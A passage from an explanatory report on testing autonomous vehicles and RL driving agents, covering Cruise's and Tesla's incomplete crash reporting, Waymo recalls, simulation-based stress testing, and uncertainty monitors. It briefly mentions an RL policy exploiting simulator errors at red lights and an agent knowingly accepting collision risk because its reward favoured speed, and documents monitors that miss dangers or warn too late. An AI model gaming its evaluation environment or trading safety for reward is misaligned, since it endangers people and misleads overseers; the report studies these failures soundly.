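Road testing would almost certainly not have revealed this failure. When Cruise recalled its 950 cars, it estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the 3/r rule, a fleet would have to drive 30 million to 300 million miles to have a 95% chance of at least one such collision. Cruise's cars had driven about 5 million miles without a human driver. A simulation could have revealed the failure much sooner if someone had thought to include a person under the car.

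Cruise also failed to disclose the crash fully. Its staff met regulators the day after the crash and tried to play the full video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that a poor internet connection may have kept the regulators from seeing the dragging, and that the staff did not mention the dragging. Cruise also left it out of its early written reports to NHTSA. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. In 2024, Cruise agreed to a $1.5 million civil penalty and, in a separate criminal case, admitted filing a false report. The California State Assembly lists Cruise as the only company to have lost both its permit to carry passengers and its permit to test without a driver.

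Evidence about self-driving fleets depends on what their operators report. Waymo, for example, supplies its own mileage, incident counts and explanations of causes. Regulators can demand documents and compare them with police reports, but they usually depend on the company to tell them what the car's sensors recorded.

### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla started a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in each car as a safety monitor. It reported several crashes to NHTSA in the first few months and had the agency withhold the written descriptions as confidential business information. The public versions of the reports showed roughly when each crash happened and how badly anyone was hurt, but not what the car did. Teoh and colleagues' method of judging each crash by its description can't be used on these reports.

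The larger gap is that Tesla doesn't publish its driverless mileage, so nobody outside the company can work out whether its cars crash more or less often than human drivers, or whether an update has made them safer. If a company reported ten crashes that a human driver would also have reported to the police, its rate would be 50 crashes per million miles if its cars had driven 200,000 miles, but only 2 per million if they had driven 5 million. The first rate is about 12 times the human rate in the IIHS study, and the second is half of it. Outsiders would also need to know which miles had a monitor on board, because the monitor may have prevented some crashes.

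On 3 September 2026, Tesla put its first Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, into commercial service in Austin. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) describes an audit that the agency opened the same day. The audit examines how Tesla certified that the vehicle meets federal standards, some of which may not apply to a car without manual controls. It does not investigate how well the Cybercab drives.

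### Released too early, or learning on the job?

One reading of this record is that Waymo released its cars before they were ready. Even learner drivers hear about school buses, traffic cones, floods and police officers. The children and road workers the cars put at risk had not agreed to be part of a test. The failed repairs are perhaps more worrying than the original faults, because they suggest that the company did not fully understand what had gone wrong. Waymo returned to the freeways nine days after it began installing the June update, and by October its cars were entering closed lanes again.

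Waymo describes recalls as "standard steps" in refining its technology as it moves into more complex conditions. Any new driver makes mistakes, but a software update can correct a whole fleet, which isn't possible with human drivers. Waymo found the first school-bus incident through its own monitoring rather than from a citation, and it updated more than 3,000 cars within two weeks. Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, often enough that Waymo's safety board looked at their rates before deciding on the recall.

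By Waymo's benchmark, its cars have had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same miles. If that is even roughly right, keeping the cars off all roads until they could handle every closed lane would have led to more injuries.

But this defence applies only to city streets, where those miles were driven. Waymo has published no comparison with human drivers on freeways. It could have kept its city service and waited longer to use freeways, as it is doing now. The defence also assumes that corrections come quickly and work, which was not always true even for simple faults. Waymos hit gates, chains and similar objects 16 times between 2022 and 2024, without injuring anyone, according to FOX 26 Houston's *Waymo recalls over 1,200 self-driving cars after minor crashes* (2025). The recall covers all software from before November 2024, according to NHTSA's *Part 573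 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025).

One open case could strengthen either reading. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, are examining the crash.

Learning after release is easiest to defend for faults as rare as the one in the Cruise car, because no affordable amount of test driving would expose them. The closed lanes are the hardest case to defend, because a company can find them on a roadworks schedule. Before the freeways reopen, California's DMV wants proof that Waymo's cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. If "reliably" means wrongly entering fewer than one closure in 10,000, Waymo's cars would have to handle about 30,000 varied closures without a wrong entry to show this with 95% confidence,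 far more than Waymo could stage on a test track.

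## Can simulation replace miles on the road?

A company can't stage 30,000 different lane closures on a test track, but it could simulate them. Simulated miles also accumulate quickly. In less than ten days of training, GigaFlow's agents drove more than three times as far as Waymo's driverless cars had driven by June 2026. Whether simulation can replace road miles depends on how efficiently testers can find rare failures in simulation and whether the car would behave the same way on the road.

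### Making rare events common

Even in a simulator, measuring the rate of a rare failure by random driving is slow. As with crashes on the road, the precision of the estimate depends on the number of failures observed. Estimating the rate with a typical error of 10% takes about 100 failures, which means about 100 million runs for an agent that fails once in a million runs.

Most of those runs are uneventful. Importance sampling saves effort by simulating dangerous events more often than they really happen and then correcting for the change. Let P(x) be the probability of a situation x in real traffic and Q(x) its probability in the simulator. If Cᵢ is 1 when run i ends in failure and 0 otherwise, the estimated failure rate is

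(1/n) Σ Cᵢ × P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)

The weight of a run is P/Q, its probability on the road divided by its probability in the simulator. If the simulator makes a situation 1,000 times as common as it really is, each failure in that situation counts as a thousandth of a failure.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van on one trip in 10,000, the car hits one in 100 of these pedestrians, and it never crashes otherwise. Its true crash rate is one in a million trips. A tester simulates 20,000 trips and puts the pedestrian in half of them. About 100 trips end in a crash. Each crash is weighted by the pedestrian's real frequency divided by the simulated frequency, which is 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. The estimated crash rate is therefore 100 × 0.0002/20,000, or about one in a million. It would take about 100 million ordinary trips to see as many crashes.

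The reduction in simulated trips depends on knowing which situations are dangerous. Suppose the car also crashes on one ordinary trip in 500,000 because of a fault that nobody suspects. The true crash rate is then three in a million, but the 10,000 simulated trips without a pedestrian have only a 2% chance of revealing this fault. The tester will nearly always estimate a rate of about one in a million, based on enough simulated crashes that the estimate looks precise.

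### Searching for failures

Testers can also train a program to find dangerous situations. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) at DeepMind built a network that predicts where an RL agent will fail. A good agent fails too rarely to provide many examples, so they trained the network on the failures of earlier, weaker versions of the same agent. One of their agents drove in a racing simulator, where each run had a track of a different shape and any collision with a wall counted as a failure. They used the network to pick, from many tracks, the one with the highest predicted risk of a crash. After five minutes of training the network, this cut the average time to find a crash from 2.7 hours to about a minute.

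Measuring the failure rate requires a weaker bias toward dangerous situations, because the tester also needs results from situations that look fairly safe. Uesato and colleagues showed that the estimate is most precise when the tester scales each situation's usual frequency in proportion to the square root of its failure probability. If the agent is 100 times as likely to fail on one kind of track as on another, the tester should scale up the first kind only ten times as much as the second.

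The researchers also tried to pick the most reliable of 50 saved versions of an agent that keeps a simulated human body standing. In random tests, 36 of the versions never failed, so the researchers couldn't rank them. With targeted tests, they found a version at least three times as reliable as the one they would have picked after random testing. A company choosing between several retrained driving policies has the same problem.

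The method works only if the final agent fails in ways that resemble its earlier failures. Uesato and colleagues also tried the simpler approach of retesting an agent in every situation where it had failed during training. For one agent, the retests found no failures, although the agent still failed in other situations.

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) applied RL to the traffic around the car under test. The simulated vehicles normally behave like drivers in recorded traffic. At selected moments, a trained network raises the chance that one of them makes a dangerous move, such as cutting in front of the car. The network's reward is higher when its choices make the estimated crash rate more precise. Feng and colleagues removed more than 99% of the time steps from its training, because most moments in traffic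 contain no danger and are of no use for training the network.

| Test | Ordinary runs needed | Targeted runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues: find one crash on a racing track | 1,000 | 5 |
| Uesato and colleagues: estimate that crash rate to within a factor of three | 11,000 | 750 |
| Feng and colleagues: estimate the crash rate on 400 m of two-lane highway | 190 million | 91,000 |
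| Feng and colleagues: the same for 25 km of three-lane highway | 1.7 million | 1,800 |
| Feng and colleagues: the same for a real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 |

(Feng and colleagues' estimates are precise to within 30%. In the last row, the real car drove among simulated vehicles.)

On the 400 m stretch, the trained traffic made crashes about 20,000 times as common but cut the number of runs needed only by a factor of about 2,100, because the crashes had unequal weights. An estimate that depends heavily on a few crashes is less precise, so Feng and colleagues needed about 290 crashes where ordinary sampling needs about 30.

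The method's crash rates agreed with those from 234 million runs in ordinary simulated traffic, but this check compares one simulation with another. The simulator also varied only the shape of the road and the behaviour of other vehicles. It left out the weather and temporary changes to the road, so a car that drives into closed lanes could have passed.

Adaptive stress testing uses RL in another way. One agent drives while a second disturbs it and tries to cause a crash with the most probable disturbances it can find. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tried this on the planning software of Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving lorries. In their scenario, a car cuts in front of the lorry on a highway, and the second agent adds errors to the position where the lorry perceives the car. At each step,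 the second agent receives

log p(a)

where p(a) is the probability density of the error a, so improbable errors cost it reward. A run that ends without a collision brings a further penalty of α + c × d, where d is the closest that the two vehicles came and α and c are constants. The penalty pushes the agent towards near misses first and then towards collisions.

In 2,000 runs with random errors, the lorry never hit the car. By the 3/r rule, this shows only that it fails in fewer than about one run in 670. After training, the second agent caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs. It was choosing errors that would cause crashes, and it mostly found the same kind of crash repeatedly, so this figure is not a crash rate.

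Warner and colleagues also trained a generative network on the most dangerous errors found so far. Its output caused only nine collisions in 300 runs, but they were more varied and came from far more probable errors. In four of the nine, the lorry would have had to brake harder than it physically can. The other five were failures of the planner, which engineers can study and correct. Nobody can tell from these results how often such failures would occur on a highway, because Warner and colleagues assumed an upper limit for the sensor errors instead of measuring them, and did not compare the simulator with the road.

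### How closely do simulated drives match real ones?

Faster searching doesn't make a simulator more accurate. Feng and colleagues gave the driving software the positions of other vehicles directly, as did Warner and colleagues, so neither group's simulated tests covered how well the software interprets camera images. Simulated sensor data is needed to test that.

One way to produce such data is neural reconstruction, in which a program builds a three-dimensional model of a real scene from recordings. In a common version, Gaussian splatting, the model consists of many small coloured blobs that a computer can draw from new viewpoints. *Cam2Sim* (2026) compared the same driving system on a real road, in a conventional simulator and in a simulator with images from Gaussian splatting, with three runs in each setting. The reconstructed images brought the car's path closer to the one it took on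 the road. However, Waymo points out that these images break down when the simulated car strays far from the recorded route, because the recording lacks the necessary views.

In February 2026, Waymo announced an alternative, the Waymo World Model, which generates scenes instead of reconstructing them. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large and varied set of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce camera images and lidar output, which records distances measured with lasers. Engineers can change the weather with a written instruction, rearrange the other road users, or make the car act differently than it did in a recording. They can also turn ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation of what a Waymo's sensors would have detected. Waymo's example scenes include a tornado, an elephant and snow on the Golden Gate Bridge.

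The model can therefore produce situations that the fleet has never met. But the less often the fleet has met a situation, the less real sensor data Waymo has to check the simulation against. Being able to simulate a hazard also doesn't ensure that the cars will handle it safely. One of the February examples shows a flooded cul-de-sac, yet that spring Waymo recalled its cars because they might drive into floodwater. Any floods Waymo had simulated by then had not led it to correct this fault.

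Waabi, a developer of self-driving lorries, has published a measure of its simulator's realism. As its chief executive explains in *Simulator realism* (Urtasun, 2025), engineers recreate a real drive in the simulator, including the other road users, the weather and the light. The same software release then drives through the copy, usually for some tens of seconds, and they compare its path with the one it took on the road:

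realism score = (1 − average relative distance between the paths) × 100

Waabi's simulator scored 99.7% on a measure of whether a lorry drives the same way in simulation as on the road. For testing, this matters more than whether the images look real. Urtasun also gives a good reason to compare individual drives instead of overall statistics. A lorry might brake hard equally often in simulation and on the road, but for different reasons, falsely detecting pedestrians in one and pieces of tyre in the other.

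A score of 99.7% still leaves room for important differences. If the distance is relative to the length of the drive, the score allows an average gap of 1.5 m over a 500 m stretch, which could be the difference between a near miss and a collision. The average can also hide a large mismatch, since 99 perfect matches and one drive that differs by 30% would give the same score. Urtasun's five examples are lane changes and merges on highways, and she does not give the number of tests. She told Tech Brew (2025) that a match across many situations that reflect reality would basically prove there is no difference between simulation and the real world. That conclusion would be reasonable for situations like those tested, but emergencies are hard to include because somebody has to drive through each one first.

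Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, used paired drives to correct a simulator instead of grading it. In its simplest form, their estimate of an average on the road is

average in simulation + average of (real − simulated) over the paired drives

If the car passes other vehicles 0.5 m closer on the road than in the paired simulations, the formula subtracts 0.5 m from the simulated average. With n paired drives, k extra simulated ones and a correlation of ρ between real and simulated results, the best version of this method multiplies the variance of the estimate by

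1 − ρ²k/(n + k)

A team at NVIDIA paired 138 real drives through intersections with simulated ones and ran 781 additional simulations. The closest distance to another vehicle in the real drives had a correlation of 0.995 with the distance in the paired simulations. Combined with the simulations, the 138 real drives gave as precise an average of this distance as 807 real drives would have given alone.

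The method also shows when a simulator helps little. Luo and colleagues tested a four-legged robot that had learned to walk by RL in simulation. The correlation between its simulated and real errors in following speed commands was only 0.07, so the simulations improved the estimate by less than 1%. A learned correction raised the correlation to 0.62, but the gain in precision was still modest.

Luo and colleagues estimated averages, which do not show how often rare crashes happen, so a simulator could match the real average and still miss the worst cases. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) reviewed 235 studies and found that 132 compared simulated results directly with real ones. Only 34 of the 235 measured safety outcomes such as collisions, while 107 measured sensor data or perception. The researchers note that a more realistic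 image may not change how the car behaves, whereas a small timing error can decide whether it brakes soon enough.

One recommendation is to run the same scenarios in simulation and in reality and publish every combination of passes and failures. A company could do this for 1,000 scenarios, for example.

| | Passes in reality | Fails in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Passes in simulation | 975 | 5 |
| Fails in simulation | 15 | 5 |

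Simulated and real tests agree in 98% of scenarios, but the simulator misses five of the ten real failures. Its 15 false alarms waste engineers' time, but the missed failures could reach the road. Running the simulator more often would not help if it makes the same mistake every time.

### Dangers missing from the simulator

A simulator contains only the dangers that its makers or their data supplied. For example, according to *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025), the widely used CARLA simulator did not include potholes or brick surfaces, which strongly affect real driving. An RL policy may also learn to exploit a simulator's errors, as the Tartu policies did at red lights. A test in the same simulator would then count this behavior as good driving.

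AI-generated driving worlds raise a related worry. In Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman objects that "you have AI talking to AI" and asks where the ground truth is. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to NHTSA, calls it "the ultimate in hubris" to use simulated data both to build world models and to validate them. Waymo replied by pointing to its crash record, which is good evidence that a company can rely heavily on simulation and still produce a car that crashes less than human drivers. But that evidence comes from miles driven on the road, so a company without such miles could not offer it.

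A partial remedy is to train a policy in one simulator and test it in another. In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy partly in AlpaSim, a simulator that reconstructs recorded drives, and tested it in two other reconstruction simulators. They compared it with py123d_garage, another policy trained in AlpaSim, and with WA-JEPA, which was not trained there.

| Policy | AlpaSim | HUGSIM | Odyssey |
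|---|---|---|---|
| Lao Siji | 0.907 | 0.460 | 49.4 |
| py123d_garage | 0.774 | 0.457 | 55.2 |
| WA-JEPA | 0.331 | 0.461 | 36.2 |

(Each simulator has its own scoring system, so only scores within a column are comparable.)

In AlpaSim, Lao Siji scored almost three times as much as WA-JEPA, but in HUGSIM their scores were level. In Odyssey, the policies trained in AlpaSim again did better than the others, though their order was reversed. Some of what they learned in AlpaSim evidently carried over, but a developer who tested only there would have overestimated the gain. Even if the results from all three simulators agreed, they would not be conclusive, because all three reconstruct recorded drives and may therefore lack the same dangers.

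Developers can check a simulator against recorded events, especially known failures. For example, Waymo's August 2025 release sometimes drove on past stopped school buses. If that release waits for every simulated bus, the simulator lacks whatever caused the error. The test should also run in closed loop, so that the recorded road users can react to the car. Even a simulator that reproduces every known failure may not reproduce one that has yet to occur on the road.

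The most demanding reply is to put a limit on the simulator's error. Every failure on the road is one that the simulator would either have revealed or have missed, so

P(fails on road) ≤ P(fails in simulator) + P(passes in simulator but fails on road)

Importance sampling can reduce the number of simulated trips needed to measure the first term, the failure rate in simulation. Measuring the second, the rate of failures the simulator misses, requires paired tests. If a company runs 10,000 ordinary trips both on the road and in the simulator, and the simulator misses no failures, the 3/r rule limits the second term to three in 10,000. A simulated failure rate of one in a million is then of little help, because the limit on missed failures is 300 times as large. Reducing that limit to one in a million would take three million real trips without a missed failure. If the car completed all of those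 trips without failing, they would limit its failure rate to one in a million without a simulator.

Paired tests are much more efficient when they concentrate on a known danger, such as the earlier example of a pedestrian who steps out on one trip in 10,000. If engineers stage this event 3,000 times on a track, with a dummy and many variations, and the simulator misses no failures, the limit on missed failures is one in 1,000 such events, or one in ten million trips. Ordinary driving would need 30 million trips to support the same limit. The staged tests must resemble the real events, but they can use a real vehicle. In Waabi's *Mixed reality testing pushes the boundaries of AV safety*, a real lorry drives on a track while a computer adds simulated road users to its sensor data, so nobody is in danger. The lorry's brakes and onboard software are real, although part of its sensor data is still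 simulated.

Simulation with staged checks can therefore replace many road miles for any danger that engineers have identified, but not for dangers they haven't thought of, such as a person trapped under the car after a collision. Road driving will eventually expose some of these, but the people nearby then depend on how the car handles a situation its developers never tested.

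## Can an agent recognise situations it cannot handle?

A car that could recognise a situation beyond its competence could slow down, stop or ask for help before making a mistake. But a trained policy produces an action for every input, including inputs unlike anything in its training. Engineers therefore have to add a way to estimate how reliable that action is.

### Chance and lack of knowledge

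An agent driving towards an intersection hidden by a tall hedge can't tell whether another car is about to emerge. More training would not remove this uncertainty, because sometimes a car comes and sometimes it doesn't. Uncertainty of this kind, which comes from chance in the world, is called aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more experience could reduce it. For example, an agent that has trained only in ordinary traffic may badly misjudge a driver who approaches at twice the speed limit.

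A careful driver approaches the hedge slowly. Similar caution may not work for an agent facing the speeding driver, because the agent's estimates for every action, including the cautious ones, could be wrong.

An agent can learn during training how much chance affects its returns. The usual estimate, Q(s, a), is an average, so it does not show how widely the possible returns vary. Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021), in *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, trained networks to estimate the whole range of returns. Their simulated lorry had to cross an intersection with blocked views and light traffic. It received 10 points for crossing and lost 10 for a collision.

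| What the agent maximised | Collisions | Average crossing time |
|---|---|---|
| Average return | 10.8% | 15.8 s |
| Average of the worst half of returns | 0.1% | 24.0 s |

(The other vehicles never braked for the lorry, so collisions were more common than they would be in real traffic.)

An agent can estimate a danger accurately and still accept it. In a scene where the first agent crashed, both agents had correctly estimated a small chance of a collision, but the first drove on at full speed because the reward function favoured speed. A reward lost 5% of its value with each second of delay, so the 10 points were worth 4.45 after 15.8 seconds and 2.92 after 24. If we assume that collisions happen as late as successful crossings, the fast policy's expected return is 4.45 × (0.892 − 0.108), or about 3.5, which is still more than the 2.9 for crossing in 24 seconds.

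### How an ensemble produces a warning

Engineers can detect an agent's lack of knowledge by training several networks, called an ensemble, for the same job and measuring how much their answers differ. In *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation* (2020), Hoel, Wolff and Laine used an ensemble to drive a simulated lorry on a three-lane highway.

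1. Ten networks start with different random weights. Each learns to estimate the expected return of every action.

2. Each network stores each new experience with a probability of one half, so the ten learn from different samples of the same driving.

3. Each network also has a random partner whose weights never change. The estimate of network k is the sum of the two outputs:

Q_k(s, a) = f_k(s, a) + β p_k(s, a)

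f_k is the part that learns, p_k is the fixed partner, and β sets the partner's influence. In familiar situations, training adjusts f_k until it compensates for p_k, so the ten sums are nearly equal. In situations far from the training data, f_k has not been trained to compensate, so the random differences remain.

4. For each action, the agent divides the standard deviation of the ten estimates by their average. It rejects any action for which this ratio exceeds a threshold, and takes the remaining action with the highest average. If no action remains, it stays in its lane and brakes hard.

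Suppose only four networks estimate the value of an action, and their estimates are 9.9, 10.0, 10.0 and 10.1. The ratio of the standard deviation to the mean is about 0.007. If the estimates are 8, 10, 11 and 11, the mean is still 10 but the ratio is 0.12. The highway agent's ratio settled at around 0.01 in traffic similar to its training traffic, so the team set the threshold at 0.02.

In another test, a stopped car blocked the lorry's lane and slower traffic blocked the next lane. Training had included no stationary vehicles. A standard agent with a single network braked too late and crashed. The ensemble's average estimate also favoured keeping speed, but its members' estimates diverged as soon as the stopped car came within the 200-metre sensor range, and the lorry braked in time. With oncoming vehicles, which were also absent from training, the ratio exceeded 0.2, ten times the threshold.

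The margin was much smaller when a car approached from behind at 55 m/s (nearly 200 km/h). The ratio for moving into its path was just over 0.025, which was enough to make the lorry wait. A threshold of 0.03 would have let the lorry pull out, although this was probably the more dangerous manoeuvre. The size of the disagreement measures how unfamiliar a situation is, and can be a poor guide to how dangerous it is.

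These were single demonstrations, whereas Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections*, measured collisions over many trials. Rejecting uncertain actions prevented every collision in 100 test trials that resembled the training, although by the 3/r rule this rules out only collision rates above about 3%. It also prevented most collisions when other cars drove at up to 20 m/s, compared with at most 12 m/s in training. Some of the prevented collisions involved situations that were rare in training rather than absent from it.

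The 2021 study combined both kinds of uncertainty. The lorry stopped before the intersection, if it still could, whenever the range of possible returns or the disagreement between networks was too large. Each agent drove 1,000 test trials in dense traffic like the traffic it trained in.

| Agent | Collisions | Average crossing time |
|---|---|---|
| Single standard network | 4.0% | 31.7 s |
| Ensemble, no limits | 0.9% | 32.0 s |
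| Ensemble, limit on chance only | 0.3% | 47.2 s |
| Ensemble, same limit plus a limit on disagreement | 0.0% | 48.9 s |
| Ensemble, stricter limit on chance only | 0.0% | 71.1 s |

Most of the delay came from the limit on chance. Adding the limit on disagreement removed the remaining collisions and increased the delay by less than two seconds, because it flagged only a few situations, which the agent had seldom met. When the team raised the speed of other traffic beyond the training range, a strict limit on disagreement kept collisions from increasing, but the lorry more often failed to cross before the trial ended.

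Ordinary test scores are a poor guide to whether the warning works. When Hoel and colleagues varied the number of networks and the influence of the random partners (β), performance in familiar traffic changed only modestly. But in faster traffic, agents with too few networks or too small a β gave much weaker warnings. An evaluator therefore has to test the warning separately, in situations kept out of training.

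### Factorized Machine Self-Confidence

An ensemble's warning applies to one action at one moment, but a dispatcher deciding whether to send a car out needs an estimate for the whole trip, judged against a stated standard. Israelsen and colleagues, who define competence relative to such a standard, built a framework called Factorized Machine Self-Confidence to provide this estimate. The framework has five indicators, which their doughnut truck example can illustrate.

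- **Outcome assessment:** How likely is the truck to achieve the required result, according to its own model of the task?
- **Solver quality:** How good is the policy that its software found? On a very large road network, the onboard computer may run out of time before it finds a good route.
- **Model quality:** How well do the truck's assumptions about the roads, the sensors and the motorcycle gang match reality?
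- **Alignment quality:** Does the reward function express what the dispatcher wants? If it omits damage to the doughnuts, the truck may take a road full of potholes.
- **Past experience:** How has the truck performed on similar deliveries?

Israelsen and colleagues have worked out detailed calculations for the first two indicators. The other three, including those that would reveal a false model or a badly chosen reward function, are still largely ideas for future work.

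In outcome assessment, the agent uses its policy and its model to simulate the task many times from its present situation. For example, a car choosing between two junctions might simulate ten crossings of each. The agent then compares the spread of outcomes with the required standard.

| | Simulated crossing times (seconds) | Average | Within 20 s | Within 15 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junction A | 12, 13, 14, 14, 15, 15, 16, 17, 18, 26 | 16 | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
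| Junction B | 15, 15, 15, 16, 16, 16, 16, 17, 17, 17 | 16 | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The averages are equal, so they give no reason to prefer either junction. A passenger who can spare 20 seconds should choose B, and one who can spare only 15 should choose A. The counts don't show how far a run exceeds the time limit, so junction A would score nine out of ten even if its slowest run took 90 seconds. Israelsen and colleagues therefore base their indicators on margins, which measure how far outcomes fall on either side of the standard.

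Collisions need a separate standard and far more runs. A thousand simulated crossings without a collision would put an upper bound of about 0.3% on the collision rate, and that bound would apply only to the world as the car models it.

### Forecasts from a learned model

For many tasks, nobody can write an accurate model by hand. In *Competency Assessment for Autonomous Agents using Deep Generative Models* (2022), Acharya, Russell and Ahmed trained a network to predict how a situation will develop. The network generates many complete runs from only the starting state and the agent's policy. A program then turns these runs into a statement such as "80% confidence in reaching the target location within 10 minutes".

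The same team used an ensemble of such models to separate the two kinds of uncertainty in *Uncertainty Quantification for Competency Assessment of Autonomous Agents* (2022). Their measure uses entropy, which is 0 bits for a certain prediction and 1 bit for a fair coin toss:

epistemic uncertainty = entropy of the pooled prediction − average entropy of the separate predictions

If two models each give a 50% chance that a car will turn, the pooled prediction has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does each separate prediction. The difference is zero, so all the uncertainty counts as chance. If one model gives a 100% chance and the other gives 0%, the pooled prediction is still 50%, but each separate prediction has zero entropy. The difference is then 1 bit, which counts as a lack of knowledge.

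Acharya and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm that had 30 seconds to push a ball to a target.

| Condition | Uncertainty from chance | Uncertainty from lack of knowledge | Forecast chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.129 bits | 0.376 bits | 99.6% |
| Random noise added | 0.286 bits | 0.508 bits | 75.2% |
| Unfamiliar states | 0.153 bits | 0.690 bits | 84.3% |

Someone who saw only the last column would rely on the arm more in unfamiliar states than in noisy ones, although the models disagreed most about the unfamiliar states. A forecast therefore needs a second figure for how unfamiliar the situation is. Noise also increased the disagreement between models, so the method does not cleanly separate uncertainty due to noise from uncertainty due to unfamiliarity. The paper does not report the arm's actual success rates, so we can't tell whether the forecast of 84.3%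 was accurate.

A forecast made before a trip also goes out of date. In *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023) had an agent repeat its forecast whenever its observations became too surprising. They counted an observation as too surprising if the probabilities of all less likely outcomes added up to less than 0.05.

Suppose a car's model gives the following probabilities for the number of traffic cones in view: 0.80 for none, 0.14 for one, 0.05 for two and 0.01 for three. If the car detects one cone, the probabilities of the outcomes less likely than that add up to 0.06, and the car keeps its old forecast. If it detects two, the only less likely outcome has a probability of 0.01, and the car makes a new forecast.

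In a test by Conlon and colleagues, a simulated robot delivered cargo across ground with craters and patches of dust. When the obstacles moved after the start, a robot that repeated its forecasts completed significantly more of its 100 deliveries than one that relied on its first forecast. But the forecasts came from a copy of the simulator with the right rules of motion, and only the map was out of date. The experiment shows that reassessment helps when the rest of the model is correct, and there is no guarantee of that for a driving agent.

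### Learning when to act alone

A person can also judge whether the agent can handle a situation. In *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020), a competence-aware system chooses among four levels of autonomy for each action: a person performs it, approves it beforehand, supervises it and can override it, or is not involved. The system uses past approvals and overrides to estimate how the person will respond, then picks the level with the lowest expected cost.

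Suppose a delivery robot's request for approval takes one minute of a person's time, a wrong action wastes 50 minutes, and the person always spots a wrong action in advance. Asking is worthwhile if the chance of a wrong action exceeds 1 in 50. If approvals show that the chance is lower at wide, clear crossings, the robot can stop asking there.

A robot may describe situations too crudely to learn which ones it can handle. In an example from Basich and colleagues, a person approves half of a robot's attempts to open closed doors and refuses the other half, apparently at random. When the robot also considers the door's size, it finds that the person approves every attempt on light doors and refuses every attempt on heavy ones. The system looks for such inconsistent feedback and adds the feature that best explains it. In a simulated delivery task, this made the system more competent and reduced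 its costs.

By this definition, competence belongs to the person and the machine together. If the person wrongly approves a dangerous action, the system learns to perform it on its own. The method also needs someone who can answer in time. A robotaxi stopped at confusing roadworks can wait for remote help, but one travelling at highway speed may have only a second or two.

### Do warnings come in time?

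A simpler kind of monitor checks only whether the current situation resembles the training data. In *Can you trust your Agent?*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) tested whether such monitors make an RL system safer. They used a simulated robot arm that had learned to pick up a box and move it to a target, and succeeded about 99% of the time. They then changed the box in five ways and ran 100 trials with each change. They counted a trial as dangerous if the box fell to the floor, or onto the table from more than 10 cm.

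They compared three detectors. One measured the distance between the current state and the nearest state in the training data. The other two learned to predict how the arm and the box would move, and treated large prediction errors as a sign of unfamiliarity. All three looked good by a standard measure. Given one moment with a changed box and one with the ordinary box, each detector scored the changed one higher about 90% of the time.

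A warning helps only if it comes early enough to act on, so Haider and colleagues replayed each dangerous trial, stopping the arm earlier each time until the box no longer fell. They counted a warning as a success only if it came by that point. The table shows the results for the detector that did best on average.

| Change | Dangerous trials | Preventable by stopping the arm | Warned in time | False alarms in the other trials |
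|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box twice as large in each dimension | 52 | 51 | 51 | 98% |
| Box 20 times as heavy | 30 | 30 | 13 | 56% |
| Sphere instead of box | 36 | 32 | 29 | 98% |
| Box near the edge of the table | 12 | 11 | 9 | 52% |
| Box moving by itself | 68 | 27 | 20 | 100% |

(The counts in the fourth column follow from the rates that the paper reports.)

This detector warned in time in 122 of the 198 dangerous trials. In another 47, stopping the arm at any point would not have prevented the fall. A better detector might have caught the remaining 29. Of these, 17 involved the heavy box, which looks normal until the arm tries to lift it. Averaged over the five changes, the three detectors missed between 35% and 48% of the dangerous trials and raised false alarms in 81% to 85% of the other trials.

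The false alarms were correct in one sense, because the box had changed, but the arm handled the change anyway. Haider and colleagues conclude that such detectors are too sensitive, since they can't distinguish a harmless novelty from a dangerous one.

These rates come from one robot arm and should not be applied directly to cars. Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues describe research on out-of-distribution detection in RL as limited (*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*). In their driving experiments, Hoel and colleagues counted collisions and delays but did not calculate how many of the warnings were unnecessary.

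False alarms could matter even more on the road. Haider and colleagues set their detectors to flag about 1% of moments in familiar conditions. At that rate, a car that makes five decisions a second would get about 30 false alarms in an ordinary ten-minute drive.

Even a detector with fewer false alarms can raise too many when real danger is rare. The uneven agent described earlier meets 10 unusual encounters in every 10,000 and fails in one of them. If a detector flags 65% of the unusual encounters and 1% of the routine ones, and the car stops each time, the car makes about 106 stops per 10,000 encounters. These stops prevent 0.65 failures on average, or one for every 160 or so stops. If more than one stop in 160 causes a crash, the detector makes the car more dangerous. Gentle stops on a quiet street should easily stay below that rate, but sudden stops on a freeway might not.

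### When the agent is confident and wrong

An agent that uses its own model to assess its competence can repeat the model's errors. Suppose a self-driving lorry needs five seconds to clear an intersection, and the lorry's model limits other cars to 15 m/s. In the model, a car 90 metres away takes at least six seconds to arrive, so every simulated crossing succeeds and the lorry reports complete confidence. If the car is actually travelling at 23 m/s, it arrives after 3.9 seconds, while the lorry is still crossing.

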